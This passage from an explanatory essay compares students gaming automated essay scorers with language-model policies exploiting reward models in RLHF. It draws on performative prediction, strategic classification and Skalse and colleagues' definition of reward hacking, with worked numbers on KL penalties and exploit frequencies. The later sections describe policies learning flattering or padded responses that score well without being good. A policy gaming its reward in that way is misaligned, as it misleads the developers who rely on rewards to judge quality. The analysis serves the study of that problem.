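Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, ten rounds leave at most a thousandth of the original distance. If it is 0.9, ten rounds may leave about a third, and an organisation that retrains once a year could need 22 years to remove 90% of the distance.

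In the simplest example, a scorer predicts a single number θ, and the true average is then 1 + εθ. With squared error, γ equals β, so the theorem's condition is |ε| < 1. The best fit to the latest data is its average, so each new estimate is 1 plus ε times the last one.

| Round | ε = 0.5, newest data | ε = −1.2, newest data | ε = −1.2, data from all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
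| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.24 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 1.875 | −0.49 | 0.45 |

When ε is 0.5, the estimates settle at 2. When ε is −1.2, they swing from one side of the stable point (about 0.45) to the other, and each swing is 20% wider than the last.

In the last column, the organisation averages the data from every round. The old data dampens each overreaction, and the estimates settle. This may partly explain why keeping all the comparisons worked best in the four-round experiment by Wolf and colleagues, although a reward model is much more complicated than an average. If ε were +1.2, the estimates would not settle even with the old data, because each one would push the data further in the same direction. They would keep growing, but more slowly than without the old data.

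*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the three conditions fails, though it still may. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a credit scorer using data on 18,357 people, who could change three of their ten features to look more creditworthy. The condition on ε held only at 0.01, but retraining also settled at somewhat higher values. It diverged when ε was too large.

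Retraining may never settle when behaviour changes suddenly. Suppose engineers predict the share of students who will use a certain template and set a detector's strictness to match. If they predict half or more, the detector is so strict that nobody uses the template. If they predict less than half, everyone uses it. Starting from a prediction of 0, retraining gives 1, then 0, then 1 again, and no stable point exists. Perdomo and colleagues give this sequence as an abstract example, but people who abandon a template as soon as a warning circulates could behave similarly. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) describes such jumps as common in practice.

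### A stable scorer can be a bad one

Suppose a genuine essay deserves a 4 and a templated one deserves a 2, but they look identical to the engine. At first everyone writes genuine essays, and the engine gives them all a 4. Templates take less work and get the same score, so students gradually switch to them. Once everyone has switched, the retrained engine gives every essay a 2.

That engine is stable and perfectly accurate, since every essay it scores deserves a 2. But a student who wrote a genuine essay would also get a 2, after doing more work. Students therefore still have more reason to game the engine than to write well, even though there are no scoring errors for retraining to correct.

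Perdomo and colleagues prove that if the sensitivity ε is small and the loss is well behaved, a stable scorer has close to the lowest loss that any scorer could achieve once people have responded to it. This guarantee doesn't hold at higher sensitivity. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes an example in which retraining converges to the scorer with the highest loss when ε lies between γ/2β and γ/β. Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only how accurately the scorer predicts the correct scores, not whether students learn to write or a policy gives better answers.

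### What people gain and pay

Perdomo's model takes people's response to the scorer as given, whereas other models derive it from what people stand to gain by changing and how hard it would be for them to change.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) studied email spam and described the contest between filter builders and spammers as a "never-ending game". A spammer can add innocent words to a message, but each change has a cost, so the spammer makes the changes only if their total cost is less than the gain from getting the message through. If the gain is worth 5 and each extra word costs 1, the spammer will add at most four words. The filter's designer can therefore work out the lowest-cost disguise for each message and build a filter that accounts for it. In the paper's experiments, such filters could do far better than ordinary ones.

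This is more ambitious than waiting for a new exploit and retraining on it, but Dalvi and colleagues mainly analysed one move by each side and left open whether the repeated game generally has an equilibrium. They also assumed that spammers know exactly how the filter works, which Lowd and Meek call unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*. Test takers have to infer an engine's behaviour from scores and one another. Dalvi's game also assumes that honest senders never change their messages, whereas good students prepare for exams too.

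*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives an example closer to education. Children with more books at home tend to do better at school, so a school might use the number of books to decide whom to admit. Parents who find out can improve their child's chances by filling an attic with books that nobody reads.

Suppose the school wants families that originally had at least 50 books, a book costs £5, and a place is worth £100 to every family. Parents will buy up to 19 books, since 20 would cost as much as the place is worth. If the school sets its cut-off at 69, it admits exactly the families it wanted, because a family with 50 books will buy the 19 it needs, while a family with 49 won't find it worthwhile to buy 20.

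The cutoff of 69 books corrects for gaming without discouraging it. Every admitted family that started with fewer had to buy some, including families the school already wanted to admit. The correction also depends on everyone facing the same prices and valuing a place equally. If a place is worth £200 to some parents, they will buy up to 39 books and get in with as few as 30 of their own. In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017), costs differ between people and the scorer doesn't know them, so it has to learn from how people respond.

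Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods for a class of simple cost functions, such as the price of books. They also proved that, for general cost functions, even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable in the worst case. The cost function for changing an essay is unlikely to be simple, because a template changes many features at once and a student who has memorised it can reuse it.

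### When good work is cheaper than gaming

Buying unread books doesn't make a child a better student, but someone can raise an essay score by learning to write. A student who wants a higher score therefore has two ways to get it. If the higher score is worth V, gaming costs G and learning costs W, the net gains are

V − G from gaming, and V − W from learning.

Subtracting the payoff of learning from the payoff of gaming leaves W − G, because the value of the score cancels out. A student who cares only about the result will game if gaming takes less effort than learning for the same score (G < W).

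The relevant G is the effort required by the easiest exploit still available. Suppose one template takes 10 hours to learn, another takes 12, and reaching the same score through practice takes 40. Retraining the engine on the first template adds only two hours to the time gaming takes. To make practice the better choice, retraining has to remove every exploit that takes less than 40 hours. Making exploits hard to discover is not enough, because a coach who spends 500 hours finding a template and teaches it to 1,000 students has spent only half an hour per student.

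The risk of detection also discourages gaming. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models a choice between gaming, which takes little effort but may fail, and improvement, which takes more effort but is certain to work. People close to the pass mark choose gaming. Moving the pass mark changes which people game, but the overall pattern depends only on how much effort the two options take and how well they work.

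Frequent updates can make practice quicker than gaming for people who take a test repeatedly. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) cites a model in which real improvement carries over from one round to the next and gaming doesn't. If a template takes 15 hours to learn and works for only one sitting, preparing for three sittings takes 45 hours, compared with 40 hours of practice. But a student who expects to pass first time will still prefer the template, and the advantage of practice lasts only as long as the organisation keeps updating the engine.

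### Choosing what to reward

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) works out when a scoring rule can make honest effort the best choice. In its example, a student can study, cheat on a test or copy homework. An hour of studying raises both marks by 2, while an hour of cheating raises only the test mark, by 3, and an hour of copying raises only the homework mark, also by 3.

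An hour of studying adds 2 points to both the test mark and the homework mark. An hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test mark only, and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework mark only. Matching an hour of study on both marks therefore takes 40 minutes of each, or 80 minutes in total. If the teacher gives the two marks equal weight, studying is the best choice, because an hour of it adds 2 points to the final grade and an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5. If the test counts for 80%, an hour of cheating adds 2.4 points, so cheating raises the grade most.

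If cheating and copying each added 5 per hour, the student could match an hour's study in 48 minutes, and no choice of weights would make studying worthwhile. No other scoring rule would either, as long as better marks never lower the final grade, because Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any such rule can make studying worthwhile, a weighted sum can too.

Templates make essay scoring harder because, like writing practice, they improve several features at once. Suppose an hour of practice raises an essay's organisation, language and content by 1 point each, while an hour of memorising templates raises organisation and language by 3 points each but doesn't improve content. An engine that measures only organisation and language can't make practice the better choice, because students can get the same scores with templates in a third of the time.

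Adding a content score could fix this, depending on how easy content is to game. If students can memorise stock examples that raise it by 1.2 points an hour, matching an hour's practice by gaming takes 1/3 + 1/1.2, or about 1.17 hours. Practice is then the better choice only if content counts for between 67% and 83% of the total. With equal weights on the three features, an hour of templates still earns twice as much as an hour of practice. If memorised examples raise content by 2 points an hour, gaming takes only 0.83 hours, and no choice of weights makes practice the better option.

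This supports Pearson's decision to have people score content, provided that they are much harder to game than the engine and that content counts for enough of the score. The theorem does not cover detectors that lower a score when a feature is suspiciously high, so a detector might work even when reweighting cannot. The theorem also assumes that the scorer's designer knows how effort turns into features, and that students choose the best response. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes the assumption about students, because people may not understand the scorer or may be wrong about which efforts help.

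The KL penalty discourages a policy from producing responses that the starting model rarely wrote. Suppose good answers make up one in 20 of the starting model's responses and a certain exploit one in a million. With a penalty of 0.1 per nat, the optimal policy will use the exploit more often than good answers only if the exploit's reward is at least 1.08 higher (0.1 times the natural logarithm of 50,000). With a penalty of 0.01, an advantage of 0.11 is enough.

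### Why almost no imperfect reward is safe everywhere

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when a reward model can be fixed permanently, so that no policy could exploit it. The paper calls a reward hackable if some policy gets more reward than another policy that is truly better.

In one example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which are equally important. If it is rewarded only for the attic, it will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning two rooms is better. If it is rewarded equally for the attic and the bedroom but not for the kitchen, it may neglect the kitchen, but the reward is safe because the robot can never earn more by cleaning fewer rooms.

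That holds only if the robot always makes the same choice. Suppose one robot cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time. On average, the first robot earns more reward (0.5 versus 0.4) but cleans fewer rooms (0.5 versus 1.4).

Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies can choose at random with any probabilities, some change of policy will raise the reward while lowering true quality, unless the reward ranks policies exactly as true quality does or one of the two measures treats all policies as equal. The result still holds when only policies with high rewards are considered. For a finite list of policies, other safe rewards exist, except in a special case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) identifies in its correction of the original theorem.

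Language models sample their words from probabilities that training can adjust by tiny amounts, so the discouraging result is more relevant to them. However, it shows only that there is a pair of policies in which the worse one earns the higher proxy reward, and training may never move from the better policy to the worse one. Skalse and colleagues cite an experiment with deliberately imperfect rewards in which optimisation led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. They describe their definition as strict and leave open whether a hackable reward can be safe under limited optimisation.

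The repair method by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues has a much narrower guarantee. Under its assumptions, the repaired reward is safe for comparing the policy that maximises it with the reference policy, but a third policy could still exploit it.

### Who adapts, and who controls them

The theory applies differently to exams and to RLHF because testing organisations have so little control over the people who adapt to their engines.

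| | Test takers and coaches | A policy in training |
|---|---|---|
| Who searches for exploits | Many people, with new candidates every year | A model on the developer's computers |
| Feedback | About a dozen official PTE scores a year per person, plus practice engines | A reward for every response it writes during training |
| What the organisation can observe | Test responses and public advice | Everything the policy writes |
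| Return to earlier behaviour | Impossible | The developer can restart from a saved model |
| Limits on searching | Fees and limits on retakes | KL penalties and early stopping |

A policy searches for high scores much harder than test takers do. If it writes 500 responses at each step, it receives half a million rewards in 1,000 steps, and training uses all of them to adjust its behaviour. This makes a reward model's errors more dangerous than an essay engine's, but the developer can sample the policy at any time to see what it has learned.

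Perdomo's theorem assumes that using the same scorer at two different times produces the same data. That assumption is unlikely to hold for an exam. If a testing organisation left its scorer unchanged for five years, coaches would know more about it at the end than at the beginning. New students arrive each year without that knowledge, but they can learn it from existing forums and tutors. Keeping the scorer secret isn't a lasting solution, because people can work out how it behaves from the scores it gives, as Hardt's and Kleinberg's papers point out.

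A developer can come much closer to meeting this assumption. If training always starts from the same model with the same settings, the same reward model should produce roughly the same policy each time. If each round continues from the latest policy, the result also depends on the policy's history, and the theorem no longer applies directly.

The developer can also make the policy less sensitive to changes in reward by strengthening the KL penalty. With a penalty of 0.1 per nat, a 0.5-point increase in reward multiplies a response's odds by 148, compared with only about 1.6 when the penalty is 1. A stronger penalty therefore makes repeated retraining more likely to settle. An extremely strong one would make it settle immediately, because the policy would hardly improve or worsen. Testing organisations have nothing like this penalty, and a student can switch to a new template overnight.

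Neither setting satisfies all the mathematical conditions. A weighted-sum essay engine fitted by least squares can have the required curvature, but a neural network generally can't, at least when θ represents its internal weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) instead treats people's responses as depending on the model's predictions. This suits essay scoring because students react to scores and never see the weights. Nobody seems to have measured ε for test takers or language models, so the theory can't predict how many rounds either would need.

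### Why stopping works for only one model

When training ends, the developer freezes the policy's parameters. The policy can still write flattering or padded responses, but it can't learn new exploits because rewards no longer change it, so the exchange is over for that model. If the developer later uses the reward model to choose among several of the policy's responses, that choice can still favour exploits. A testing organisation can't stop test takers from learning new exploits, so the exchange continues for as long as people take the test.

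The reward model keeps the errors it had when its training stopped, and errors that do little harm with one policy may do a great deal with the next. Suppose the reward model mistakenly scores one kind of bad response 1 point above all other responses, which it scores equally, and the KL penalty is 0.1 per nat. The optimal policy multiplies the starting model's odds of writing a bad response of this kind by exp(10), or about 22,000. If the starting model writes such a response once in a million attempts, the trained policy will do so about 2% of the time. If a newer starting model writes it once in a thousand attempts, the figure rises to about 96%, with the same reward model and penalty.

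A new model may also train for longer, handle new tasks or write kinds of text that the old model couldn't. Each of these changes adds policies that the developer has never compared. A reward safe for a short list of policies can become unsafe when the list grows, and the guarantee for Hatgis-Kessell's repaired reward doesn't extend to a new model.

The developer can reuse the old comparisons and the list of known exploits, and can check the new starting model before training. A sample of 3,000 responses has about a 95% chance of including at least one instance of an exploit that occurs once in a thousand responses. For an exploit that occurs once in a million, the same chance requires about three million responses, and someone still has to recognise the exploit among them.
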